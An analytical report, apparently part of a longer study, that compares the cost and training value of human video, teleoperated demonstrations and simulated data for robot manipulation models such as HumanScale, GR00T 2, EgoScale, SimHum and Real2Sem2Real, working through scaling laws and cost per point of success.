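The software limits g to between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). If 2 cm counts as closed and 10 cm as open, fingertips 6 cm apart are recorded as a half-open gripper. The label for each hand now has eight numbers: three for position, four for orientation and one for opening. It leaves out most of what the individual fingers do.

Ma and colleagues measured how much these labels matter on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tabletop tasks. With the same 1,000 hours of video, aligning the coordinates raised the success rate in scenes with new backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%. In a separate test, a model that learned only to predict video succeeded 13.0% of the time, while one trained with hand labels for half the footage succeeded 34.8% of the time.

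Unlabelled video can still help. *Ego4WAM* (2026) pretrained a model on 15,000 hours using video prediction alone and improved its results on another simulated benchmark. But much of the value of an hour of human video evidently comes from good labels, and producing those labels is part of the cost of processing the video.

### The results and their baselines

The table shows each model's lowest error in predicting the robot's actions. The errors without pretraining are estimates based on the percentage reductions that *HumanScale* reports.

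| Pretraining | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On seen tasks, the two sources were nearly equal. On unseen tasks, more human video kept improving the model, while the loss with robot data stayed near 0.025 whether the model trained on 100 hours or 5,000.

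HumanScale found that pretraining on human video lowered the loss by 20% on unseen tasks and 6% on seen ones, compared with pretraining on robot data. The abstract gives larger gains for human video, a 24% lower loss and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher, but the body of the paper shows that these are relative to no pretraining. The abstract's phrase "with the same amount of pretraining data" makes them read like a comparison with robot data.

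The success rates come from a real AgiBot robot that placed a cup on a coaster, sorted fruit and vegetables, and used a stamp. With familiar objects, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time and the model without pretraining 40%. With new objects, the rates were 90% and 0%. The team reports no real-robot trials of a model pretrained on robot data, so these trials don't show that human video beats robot data. The team scored the 25 unseen tasks only by loss, without having a robot attempt them.

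### What another doubling buys

The team found that the loss with human video fits a logarithmic law:

L = a − b ln(D)

Here L is the loss, D is the number of pretraining hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The law accounts for 94% of the variation in loss between dataset sizes on unseen tasks, and 86% on seen ones. Under this law, multiplying the hours by a given factor lowers the loss by the same amount, however many hours there were before.

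The endpoints give a good estimate of b for unseen tasks. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours multiplies the data by 50 and lowers the loss by 0.0030, so b = 0.0030 / ln(50), or about 0.00077. Each doubling therefore lowers the loss by b × ln(2), or about 0.0005.

Getting another 0.0030 would require 50 times as much data again, or 250,000 hours. At the Chinese price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, that much processed video would cost 25 to 75 million yuan (3.7 to 11.2 million dollars). The value of one more hour is proportional to b/D, so at 5,000 hours it is a fiftieth of what it was at 100.

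By the estimates in the table, the first 100 hours lowered the unseen-task loss by about 0.0034, slightly more than the next 4,900 hours did.

A quarter of a million hours is now a realistic amount. Figure's contributors upload that much raw video in six days, and NVIDIA's GR00T 2 used 400,000 hours. But if the law held that far, the loss on unseen tasks would still be 0.0174, more than twice the present loss on tasks for which the model had robot demonstrations. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but a company that needs one particular skill would almost certainly do better to record demonstrations of it.

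### Loss and task success

A buyer can't tell from a lower loss how often the robot will succeed. Software calculates the loss by mixing random noise into the recorded actions, having the model predict the correction that would recover them, and averaging the squared error of those predictions.

During this test, the model always sees the scene as it was recorded, so its errors don't affect what it sees next. On a real robot, a grasp that is a centimetre off may knock the cup over, leaving the model with a scene it has never seen. The average also gives the brief moment of contact no more weight than the long reach before it, although the contact may decide whether the task succeeds.

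Success on a task can therefore jump while an average improves steadily. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model called DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of human video and announced that performance rises smoothly with every added hour. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the aggregate scores on 14 tasks after robot post-training: 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. But success at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. A buyer who stopped at 100,000 hours would have concluded that human video was useless for that task.

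Ma and colleagues repeated the equal-hours comparison, measuring success on RoboTwin instead of loss. They post-trained each model on 50 demonstrations per task in a plain scene, then tested it in altered scenes, with 2,500 attempts in each condition.

| Pretraining | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
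| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 45.6% | 22.4% |

Here 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data, which implies a transfer rate above 5 for pretraining. With 100 hours of each, robot data did slightly better in both kinds of altered scene, so the rate there was below 1.

Success also followed a logarithmic law. With an improved version of the model, success against new backgrounds rose from 49.1% at 100 hours of human video to 73.2% at 50,000, or about 2.7 percentage points per doubling. The extra video did not help in the scene where the robot had learned the tasks. Success there stayed between 87% and 89%, about the same as without any human video. Some of the gain against new backgrounds may come from computing power, because the team used training batches 16 times as large for 50,000 hours as for 100.

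Human video can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed. With the earlier version of the model, 5,000 hours of human video and five demonstrations per task gave better results against new backgrounds than 50 demonstrations per task without the video. Across the 50 tasks, that saves at least 2,250 demonstrations. If each takes half a minute, recording them would take only about 19 hours, so a company would need to teach very many tasks before that saving alone justified 5,000 hours of video.

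The follow-up adds a real-robot comparison that the original lacked. A model trained on 14,618 hours of robot data succeeded in 20% of 200 trials across 20 tasks, without demonstrations of any of them. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. The comparison shows that human video helps when added to a large amount of robot data, but not that it could replace that data.

### Human video or just more varied video?

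*HumanScale* used human video chosen for variety and robot data from a limited range of laboratory scenes and scripted tasks. The experiment therefore changed both who performed the movements and how varied the movements and places were.

Variety in the training data can have a large effect on its own. Ma and colleagues chose smaller sets from a 5,000-hour collection of human video in two ways. One way gave a 100-hour set with 62 tasks in 222 scenes, and the other gave a 100-hour set with 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes. The slopes of their fitted lines imply that the broader set did about eight percentage points better against new backgrounds. That is slightly more than the 6.7-point gap between human and robot data at 5,000 hours, so variety could explain most or even all of that gap.

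The flat robot curve may also be specific to the robot data in the first experiment. In the follow-up, a larger model pretrained only on robot data improved from 59.9% to 71.0% in altered scenes as the data grew from about 2,000 to 8,500 hours. It then stopped improving, scoring 70.8% at 14,600 hours. So robot data can keep helping for thousands of hours, at least with a different model and a broader dataset.

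Two further details favoured human video. *HumanScale* kept the test tasks out of the robot pretraining data but describes no similar step for the human video, which may well show people doing some of the "unseen" tasks. Such coverage is a real advantage of web video, but a company buying robot data could also choose tasks close to the ones it cares about. *HumanScale* also reports that 100 hours of its human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, compared with 8,000 in the robot data. People do move faster than robots, but part of the difference may come from how each dataset divides its recordings.

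To separate the effect of variety from that of the data's source, someone would have to pretrain on human video restricted to the tasks and scenes of the robot data, or on robot data from thousands of places. The first option would be cheap. The distinction hardly matters for many buyers, because they can get varied human video but not equally varied robot data. It matters more to someone choosing between head cameras and handheld grippers, since people can also take grippers to new places, and less information is lost when gripper data is adapted to the robot.

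The comparison also uses robot data pooled from different machines, which is less useful per hour than data from the target robot. On seen tasks, a line through the two human-video results suggests that about 1,500 hours of human video would match the 5,000 hours of robot data, a transfer rate of about 3.3 robot hours per hour of video. But Bu and colleagues found that 236 hours from AgiBot's own robots were more useful than about 2,000 hours of pooled data. If the same ratio applied here, an hour of human video would replace no more than 0.4 hours of the target robot's own teleoperation. The models and tasks differed, so 0.4 is only a rough guide, but comparing 3.3 directly with rates measured against a robot's own data would be misleading.

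### A check on three robots

Both equal-hours comparisons come from one research group. *EgoVerse*, by Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, provides a check from several laboratories, which tested human data on three robots under a shared protocol. Robots A and B had the same pair of arms, mounted upright on A and at the sides of a shoulder-like frame on B. Robot C was a humanoid with five-fingered hands.

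For each task, the laboratories combined one to five hours of robot demonstrations with ten hours of human recordings. Eight of those hours came from various places and people, and the other two showed people using the same objects in the same scene as the robot. The model trained on human and robot data together, so the study tests mixed training rather than pretraining followed by post-training.

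Human data improved performance by up to 30%, in familiar settings and with new objects and places. The exception was Robot B's grocery packing, which human data made worse. People opened the bag with both hands before filling it, as Robot A did, but Robot B's operators had held it open with one gripper and filled it with the other. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that these conflicting strategies caused the drop. If so, even accurate video of the right task can have a negative transfer rate when the robot has to do the task differently.

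Neither the eight varied hours nor the two matched hours helped much alone. Together they helped, and with the two matched hours included, performance rose as the varied data grew from two hours to eight. This seems to conflict with *HumanScale*, which used no matched human recordings, but its model had far more human video and started from a large video generator, while the EgoVerse laboratories trained much smaller models on a few hours of data. Kareer and colleagues' earlier finding that human video helps only broadly pretrained models also suggests that pretraining matters. A laboratory with a small model should probably record a couple of matched hours before it buys varied footage.

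Punamiya and colleagues also found that, once there was a moderate amount of data, adding scenes improved the model's predictions of human movements more than adding recordings in the same scenes. This supports collecting varied data but doesn't show that a robot would benefit.

### What video can't show

A video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, and the hand often hides the point of contact. This is a serious objection to using video for tasks such as inserting a plug, where the robot has to respond to resistance it can't see.

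Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, looked for the effects of this missing information. They trained video models on 300 to 30,000 hours of head-camera footage and had them predict what happens after a given frame. The models received the person's movements as input, including a skeleton drawn over the arms and hands. Software measured how much the outlines of the hands and objects in the predicted video overlapped with those in the real one.

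As the data grew, the score for hands approached 86% of the highest measurable score, while the score for objects approached only 63%. In one example, the model placed the hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong. At 30,000 hours, the object score was already at 93% of its estimated limit, so more footage of the same kind would add little. A model four times as large raised the limit only slightly. The study evaluated predicted video rather than robot success, but it suggests that the logarithmic gains may level off sooner on tasks that depend on how objects respond.

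The usual reply is that human video doesn't have to teach everything. In *HumanScale*, pretraining supplies variety, and post-training on a small amount of robot data supplies alignment by teaching the model how this robot's arms and grippers respond to commands. The robot demonstrations also give some indirect information about force, because they show which commands held the cup and which closed the drawer.

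Some evidence supports this. Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on human video alone, then post-trained it on 100 robot demonstrations per task in RoboDojo, a demanding simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 20.5% of attempts at precision tasks, about level with the best other model they compared. On a real robot, human video raised success at towel folding from 50% to 80%. So pretraining on human video helps even though the video doesn't record forces. But the model still failed about four out of five precision attempts, and post-training can teach only the contacts that its few demonstrations include.

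Most human video lacks the close-up view that a robot's wrist cameras provide. When Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras only at post-training, the success rate with new backgrounds fell from 46.1% to about 34% in the earlier version of their model and from 62.0% to 59.5% in the improved version. An extra training stage, using about 1,000 hours of human video that included wrist-camera views, raised the improved version's rate to 61.2%. A buyer whose robot has wrist cameras may therefore want some human video with wrist views, even if it costs more than ordinary head-camera video.

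## GR00T 2: 400,000 hours of human video in one model

A large company can train one model on all of these kinds of data instead of choosing between them. NVIDIA did this with GR00T 2, a world-action model it presented on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. The model is meant for robots with simple grippers, robots with five-fingered hands, and humanoids.

Huxiu gives the example of a robot pushing a part into a slot. Such a model has to predict how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Human video can help with the second prediction. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's announcement, adds that the company built GR00T 2 on Cosmos, its family of video-generating models. Like HumanScale's model, GR00T 2 therefore started with some knowledge of how scenes move.

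### What the data would cost

The hours in the table come from Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026). NVIDIA's spending isn't known, so the values are estimates based on the Chinese selling prices given earlier for robot-free and teleoperation data.

| Data | Hours | Buyer's price per hour | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human video | 402,730 | 100–300 yuan ($15–45) | 40–121 million yuan ($6.0–18.0 million) |
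| Handheld gripper | 10,184 | 100–300 yuan ($15–45) | 1.0–3.1 million yuan ($0.15–0.46 million) |
| Teleoperation | 23,500 | 500–1,000 yuan ($75–149) | 12–24 million yuan ($1.8–3.5 million) |
| Total | 436,414 | | 53–147 million yuan ($7.9–22.0 million) |

Teleoperation makes up only 5% of the hours but 16 to 22% of the estimated value.

The price for human video may be too low. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of it as Human-1M, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes video with continuous head and hand tracking and written annotations. If capture costs 100 yuan an hour and processing another 500 to 700, as ChinaTalk's expert estimated, the full set of roughly 400,000 hours would have cost 242 to 322 million yuan (36 to 48 million dollars). At the 46 to 125 dollars an hour implied by Maxinsights' revenue forecast, it would be worth 124 to 338 million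 yuan (19 to 50 million dollars).

The expert's figure is even harder to believe at this scale. It implies 19 hours of manual work for each hour of video, which would have occupied some 3,800 people for a year. NVIDIA also gives away a model, EgoHand, that does part of this work by reconstructing hand movements in 3D, so the real processing cost was probably much lower.

Human-1M and Lightwheel's free release, which is the same size, together offer any laboratory about half as much human video as GR00T 2 used.

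O'Shei writes that a fleet would take decades to record 100,000 hours of teleoperation. A hundred robots would need 25 years at AgiBot's nine-month factory average, but less than five years at the rate of the busy drinks-shop station.

### Twenty points of progress

NVIDIA trained models on different amounts of human video and tested them on 72 real-robot tasks. Huxiu reports that the progress score rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of video increased, but its text gives no intermediate results. A progress score usually gives credit for part of a task, so a robot that got halfway through every task and finished none could score 50%.

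If the lower score comes from a model trained without human video and the higher one from a model trained on all of it, each percentage point costs an average of 2 to 6 million yuan (0.3 to 0.9 million dollars) at selling prices, or 12 to 16 million yuan (1.8 to 2.4 million dollars) with the expert's processing costs.

The next percentage point would almost certainly take more than 20,000 hours. At a constant 20,000 hours per point, the score would reach 100% at about a million hours, and O'Shei reports that NVIDIA's internal collection already contains that many. The company could then get a flawless robot just by training on the rest of its collection, which is implausible.

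A logarithmic law, like the one that fitted HumanScale's results, gives a very different forecast. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the 50% model had already been trained on 4,000 hours and each tenfold increase in hours added ten points.

| Increase in human video | Progress | Cost per point at selling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 40,000 hours | 50% to 60% | 0.36–1.1 million yuan ($54,000–161,000) |
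| 40,000 to 400,000 hours | 60% to 70% | 3.6–10.8 million yuan ($0.5–1.6 million) |
| 400,000 to 4 million hours | 70% to 80% | 36–108 million yuan ($5.4–16.1 million) |

The first two rows still average about 2 to 6 million yuan per point, but each point in the last row costs 18 times as much. Someone who used that average to budget for the third step would run out of money before gaining two of the ten points.

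The cost of a point also depends on what else the model has learned. *SWAM* (2026) tested another world-action model on real tasks, including stacking cups into a pyramid, folding a towel and putting a gift in a box. Without the pretraining video, the model scored 0% for both success and progress on every task. GR00T 2's lower score was 50%, perhaps because its training still included tens of thousands of hours of robot and gripper data.

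*SWAM* compared versions of its model at four stages of training, from roughly 22,500 to 90,000 hours of video. The versions trained on more video were also trained for longer, so the comparison can't separate the value of extra data from that of extra computing. A price per point based only on data leaves out the cost of computing as well.

### The cheaper points in EgoScale

EgoScale, an earlier NVIDIA research project, gained far more from each hour of human video. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. NVIDIA calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity.

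At selling prices, the additional 19,000 hours would cost 1.9 to 5.7 million yuan (280,000 to 850,000 dollars), or about 46,000 to 139,000 yuan (6,900 to 20,700 dollars) per percentage point. That is roughly a fortieth of GR00T 2's average cost per point. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed, but much of the difference probably comes from starting with so little video.

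EgoScale's completion rate can't keep rising at the same pace either. It rose by about 9.5 points with each doubling of hours, which would take it to 100% at around 170,000 hours. GR00T 2 used more than twice that much human video and reached 70% on its own tasks. The logarithmic law describes EgoScale's prediction loss, which can keep falling after a robot has little left to gain on a particular set of tasks.

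EgoScale's full collection contained 20,854 hours of video. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand in every frame, then converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independently moving joints. Training the model to predict all the joint angles worked better than training it to predict only the wrist or the fingertips. HumanScale's labels, by contrast, represented each hand as a gripper that opens and closes.

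The project also relied on a small set of matched human and robot demonstrations. People wearing gloves and wrist trackers recorded about 50 hours, with wrist cameras placed as on the robot, and the team added about four hours of robot data. The model trained on this set after the large video collection and before learning the final tasks. At 800 yuan an hour for the human part and 1,000 for the robot part, the set would cost 44,000 yuan (6,600 dollars), at most about 2% of the value of the large collection.

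Those 54 hours may have mattered far more than their price suggests. In *EgoVerse*, several hours of varied human recordings helped little until the laboratories added two hours that matched the robot's scene and objects. EgoScale's result therefore shows what more human video can do when the model also gets matched data and the robot's hand is built much like a human one. The pretraining still gave large gains on a three-fingered Unitree hand, so the robot's hand doesn't have to closely resemble a human one.

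The matched data may also help explain why EgoScale's robot improved at tasks that need fingers, while the models in *EgoStudy* did not consistently improve at predicting fingertip positions. But the two projects also used different labels and measured different things.

### Three minutes on the robot

NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. The team fine-tuned the model on either one or five demonstrations per task:

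| Demonstrations per task | Average success | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

Docca writes that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations. The 40% average also reflects how often it succeeded at each task. If both figures come from the same trials, with an equal number per task, the model never succeeded at ten tasks and succeeded 50% of the time on average at the other 40.

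Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. At the Chinese selling price for teleoperation, three minutes cost 25 to 50 yuan (3.70 to 7.50 dollars). All 50 tasks would cost 1,250 to 2,500 yuan (186 to 373 dollars), or 23 to 45 yuan (3.40 to 6.80 dollars) per percentage point of average success.

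A laboratory probably couldn't buy three minutes at that price. Someone has to set up the scene, and at the yield of AgiBot's drinks-shop station, three usable minutes take about 38 to 48 minutes of an operator's time. CAICT estimates that small operations spend several thousand yuan per usable hour, which would put the cost at a few hundred yuan per task. That is still tiny compared with the cost of pretraining.

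The first demonstration raised the success rate by 31 percentage points, and the next four raised it by six each. Those four were still worth having for a company that needs a reliable robot, because they cut the failure rate from about one attempt in three to one in twenty.

A point gained from demonstrations cost roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as a point gained from human video, but this ratio is a poor measure of their relative value. The demonstrations each taught one task, while the video improved the average across 72. The two tests also scored different things, success in one and progress in the other. The demonstrations worked so well only because the model had already trained on more than 400,000 hours of other data.

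For comparison, the HiFi-UMI team's models succeeded in 54 to 74% of trials after three to seven hours of teleoperation per task. Those tasks may have been harder, but the gap between hours and minutes is still large. GR00T 2 had presumably learned to reach, grasp and release in its earlier training, so it needed the demonstrations only to learn what was particular to each task.

The credit each kind of data gets depends on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. If five demonstrations without pretraining would have produced 0% success, for example, counting the pretraining first credits it with 40 percentage points and the demonstrations with 55, while counting the demonstrations first credits the pretraining with all 95.

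A buyer needs to know how much another hour of data would add to what it already uses. NVIDIA plans to release GR00T 2's weights, the trained parameters of its network, in December 2026. A laboratory that starts from them doesn't have to pay for the pretraining data and should first pay for a few demonstrations of the task it wants done. A company that trains its own model from scratch would get little from the same few demonstrations.

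Success can also improve without more data. Le Fil Robotique reports that marking where to pick up and put down an object raised a YAM arm's success on short tasks from 40% to 92%. Many of the failures without marks therefore probably came from choosing the wrong object or place, and a demonstration may help largely by making that choice clear. Marks need no robot data, but a person or another model has to supply them.

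A general-purpose reasoning model can also supervise the robot. In tests with three kinds of toy, GR00T 2 alone completed 71 to 84 of 100 assemblies. When a reasoning model planned the steps, checked the results and used other tools after a mistake, the robot completed 97 or 98.

Such models can even control a robot themselves. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, built mainly for programming and reasoning, scored 64.9% on the 42 two-armed tasks of the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, more than most models trained specifically for robots. Speed is still an obstacle. On a different benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, while a smaller version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds. If general-purpose models become fast enough, they could replace some of the data robot companies now buy.

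### Skills from another body

GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations by a person or a different robot. In one test, a robot with a five-fingered hand had to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper. It succeeded 65% of the time, although the model's training data showed only people doing this task. In another test, a YAM arm assembled a toy dump truck in 60% of trials after the model was trained on handheld-gripper demonstrations of the task.

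Docca describes this as transfer without robot demonstrations, meaning demonstrations of the particular task. Huxiu notes that the model still needs some general movement data from the target robot to adapt to its hardware. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* says a model can adapt to a new body through fine-tuning on a small amount of play data, which records a robot handling objects without a set task, or through 10 to 20 minutes of adaptation using video alone. It describes transfer between very different bodies as an open challenge.

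The cost of this general data is incurred once per robot and shared across all its tasks. If a new robot needed, for illustration, ten hours of it, the data would cost 5,000 to 10,000 yuan (750 to 1,490 dollars) at the teleoperation price. Spread over 100 tasks, that would be 50 to 100 yuan (7.50 to 15 dollars) per task.

Once the robot has that data, replacing its task demonstrations with human ones saves little money, because five robot demonstrations cost only 25 to 50 yuan at the selling price. Human demonstrations are more useful when the task is hard to teleoperate. For example, wet filter paper tears easily, and an operator who can't feel what the robot is touching might ruin many sheets before recording five good demonstrations.

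## Simulation: GPU time in place of operators

A simulator can repeat a delicate task thousands of times with no wasted materials and no operator to pay. The GPU time costs very little, and most of the expense is in building the scenes. Each simulated episode is also less useful for training a real robot than a teleoperated one.

### How software makes a demonstration

An automatic pipeline first builds a scene from 3D models of the robot, the table and the objects, choosing their positions at random within set limits. It then produces a movement, either by planning one from scratch or by adapting an existing one. The simulator runs the movement and renders what the robot's cameras would see, usually with random lighting and textures. The software discards failed attempts. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, uses both approaches. It synthesises whole-body motions for some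 tasks, and it adapts recorded demonstrations to new starting positions, keeping the runs that succeed.

The last step replaces a human inspector with a program. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so the program can check whether the mug ended up on the tray, and failed attempts waste only GPU time.

Some simulated data still needs an operator. In *LocoManiLab*, people wearing virtual-reality headsets produced most of the demonstrations, controlling a simulated humanoid for 51.5 hours of data and a real one for about 9. *RynnWorld-Teleop* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robot with a learned world model, but a person still supplies the movement. Replacing the robot saves its cost but no labour, so it would help a Chinese producer much more than an American one.

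### SimHum: three GPU-hours per task

*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic simulation with human demonstrations in a method called SimHum. The simulated data contains movements the robot can perform, but its pictures look artificial, so the method adds human data, which has real pictures but shows a human body instead of the robot's. The network therefore has separate input and output parts for each source, with a shared core between them. After pretraining, the team keeps the part that learned to interpret real pictures from the human data and the parts that learned robot movements from the simulation, then fine-tunes the combination on 80 teleoperated episodes per task.

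The pretraining loss is a weighted average:

L = (1 − α) × L_sim + α × L_human

Here α is the share of human data in each training batch. This way of setting the mix comes from *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), a study of how best to combine simulated and real robot data. SimHum performed best with α near 50%. It performed much worse in new scenes at 10%, and worse everywhere at 90%.

The team used the simulator RoboTwin 2.0 to generate 500 episodes for each of four two-armed tasks: stacking bowls, pressing a bell, putting bread in a cabinet and lifting a roller. Each set takes about three hours to generate on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, or about 22 seconds per episode. Assuming the card rents for 1 dollar (6.7 yuan) an hour, half the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the simulated data for one task costs about 3 dollars (20 yuan). Doubling the rent would raise that to about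 6 dollars.

The table shows average success on the four tasks. Every version had the same 80 teleoperated episodes per task.

| Pretraining data | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| Human demonstrations | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Simulation | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Both | 67.5% | 62.5% |

On its own, simulation raised success by 7.5 percentage points in familiar scenes, which could be chance, and by about 19 in new ones. When the model also had human demonstrations, adding simulation raised success by 25 points in familiar scenes and 40 in new ones. With demonstrations, the same 3 dollars of GPU time therefore produced roughly three times the gain in familiar scenes and twice the gain in new ones.

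Another test suggests why. The team kept the bowls within a three-by-three grid of positions in both the human and the teleoperated demonstrations, while the simulator placed them over a wider area. The team then tested the robot on a four-by-four grid. Without simulation, the robot's progress score fell from about 61% at familiar positions to 24% at new ones. With simulation, it fell from 84% to 60%. The human data helped the robot handle new backgrounds. When the team removed the variety of backgrounds from that data, success with a new background fell from 80% to 20%.

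A laboratory that starts from a broadly pretrained model has less to gain from simulated and human data. The versions in the table had no earlier robot training. On the bowl task in new scenes, the version without pretraining data succeeded 15% of the time and SimHum 75%. But π0.5, fine-tuned on the same 80 teleoperated episodes and none of the simulated or human data, reached 55%. SimHum's advantage over π0.5 was therefore 20 points, or four trials out of 20.

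### A budget in which simulation is free

Fang and colleagues also compared the methods on equal collection time, using the bowl task in new scenes. In eight hours, a team could record 160 teleoperated episodes. For SimHum, the same eight hours went to 80 teleoperated episodes and 400 human demonstrations, four hours for each set, and training also used 400 simulated episodes. SimHum succeeded 45 percentage points more often than teleoperation alone. The comparison doesn't count simulation time, because the GPU can run while people work.

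Charging for the GPU would barely change the result. At the measured average rate, 400 episodes take 2.4 GPU-hours, or 2.40 dollars (16 yuan). The budget also leaves out the human work of preparing the simulation, which matters more. Somebody had to give the simulated robot the same joints as the real one and match the simulated tasks to the real ones.

The eight-hour results confirm that the benefit of simulation depended heavily on the other data. Adding 400 simulated episodes raised success by only 10 points, or two trials out of 20, when the other data was 160 teleoperated episodes, but by 50 points when it was 80 teleoperated episodes and 400 human demonstrations.

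Preparing the simulation could easily use up the labour saved on a single task. With eight teleoperated demonstrations, SimHum did about as well in new scenes as a model trained on 160 teleoperated demonstrations alone. At the study's pace of 20 an hour, the other 152 would have taken 7.6 hours. But SimHum also used 500 human demonstrations, which take about five hours to record. If one person does each job, SimHum saves about 2.6 hours of labour and 7.6 hours of robot time. An engineer who spent an afternoon adjusting the simulated task would cancel the saving in labour.

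### Real2Sem2Real: one video and many mugs

*Real2Sem2Real* needs much less preparation for each task, because its software copies the movement and the objects from the real world. A person performs the task once in front of an ordinary camera and scans the objects with a phone. The software builds a 3D model of each object, then finds the object's position in every frame of the video by adjusting a rendering of the model until it matches the frame. To choose a grasp, it centres the gripper at the midpoint between the tips of the person's thumb and index finger, then searches nearby for a position that doesn't collide with anything.

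The gripper's target at time t is then:

B⁻¹ × T(t) × G

Here T(t) is the object's position and orientation, G is the grasp relative to the object, and B is the position and orientation of the robot's base. Since the grasp moves with the object, the software can put the mug somewhere else and recalculate the movement for any arm with a two-fingered gripper. It adjusts the beginning of the path to fit the new starting point and leaves the end as the person performed it. It also discards any episode in which the arm would miss its target or hit itself. The 3.6 seconds per episode given earlier, and therefore the price, already include these discarded attempts.

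The software can also swap the objects. It uses photographs to generate "digital cousins", which are 3D models of other mugs and coffee machines. Generating ten takes about seven minutes on an RTX 5090. The software aligns each cousin's parts with the original's, handle to handle and tray to tray, so the mug still lands where coffee would fall into it. Sixteen mugs and nine machines give 144 possible pairs.

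The team fine-tuned π0.5 on different sets of episodes and had a real arm place mugs on coffee machines. Each of the main comparisons used 50 trials.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation, one mug and one machine | 10–12% |
| Teleoperation, four mugs and four machines, 150 demonstrations | 62% |
| Simulation, one mug and one machine, 660 to 2,000 episodes | 36–38% |
| Simulation with cousins, about 1,320 episodes | about 62% |
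| Simulation with cousins, 2,000 episodes | 90% |

With a single mug and machine, simulated episodes after the first 660 cost a fraction of a cent each but did not improve the robot's performance. With cousins, the last 680 episodes raised the success rate from 62% to 90% and took 41 minutes of GPU time, which cost about 70 cents.

Simulation with cousins matched or beat 150 teleoperated demonstrations on all four tasks and both robots. Some of that advantage comes from the range of objects, because the operators used only four mugs and four machines, and the test included three more of each. The operators could have used more objects, but the team didn't test 150 demonstrations covering all 16 mugs. The drill task is a fairer comparison because both methods used the same four drills, and simulation still did at least as well as teleoperation.

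### About eight simulated episodes for one real one

In the coffee machine results, 1,320 simulated episodes were as useful as 150 teleoperated ones, a ratio of 8.8 to 1. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, because a result of 62% over 50 trials is imprecise.

*InternData-A1* (2025) reports a similar ratio for a different pipeline. On four tasks whose simulated and real set-ups matched closely, fewer than 1,600 simulated samples did as well as 200 real ones, a ratio of less than eight to one. Shaip's *Robot Training Data Strategy* also gives a ratio of about eight for tasks like those in the training data. It attributes the figure to a "data utilization law", presumably the one Shi, Zhu and colleagues propose in *Teleoperation, Simulation, or Human Video?* (2026). Shaip sells data services and doesn't describe the experiment, so its figure adds little to the other two.

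A ratio of eight simulated episodes to one teleoperated episode means a transfer rate of 0.125 if the episodes last equally long. By analogy with a useful hour, a useful episode is the number of simulated episodes needed to replace one teleoperated episode. The table assumes each GPU costs 1 dollar an hour and applies the ratio of eight to SimHum, which didn't measure its own.

| | SimHum | Real2Sem2Real | InternData-A1 |
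|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time per episode | 22 s | 4.7 s, with set-up | 39 s |
| Cost per episode | 0.04 yuan ($0.006) | 0.009 yuan ($0.0013) | 0.07 yuan ($0.011) |
| Simulated episodes per teleoperated one | 8 (assumed) | 8.8 | 8 |
| Cost per useful episode | 0.32 yuan ($0.05) | 0.08 yuan ($0.01) | 0.58 yuan ($0.09) |

An operator and robot at AgiBot's station cost about 56 to 59 yuan (8.30 to 8.80 dollars) per working hour. At that rate, a 48-second demonstration like those in *Real2Sem2Real* costs about 0.74 to 0.78 yuan (11 to 12 cents), roughly ten times as much as a useful simulated episode. SimHum's teleoperated episodes averaged about 108 seconds and would cost around 1.70 yuan (25 cents) each, five times as much as simulation. The gap is much wider in the United States, where operators cost much more but GPUs cost about the same. The 48-second demonstration would cost 51 to 57 cents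 there, about 50 times the simulated price.

These prices leave out training, which takes longer on a dataset eight times as large. The Real2Sem2Real team trained for 58,000 to 93,000 steps on simulated data and 30,000 on teleoperated data. If a GPU ran two steps a second, the extra steps would take about four to nine hours, longer than it took to generate the episodes. That would cost only a few dollars at consumer rates, but for a single task it could be several times the price of the data.

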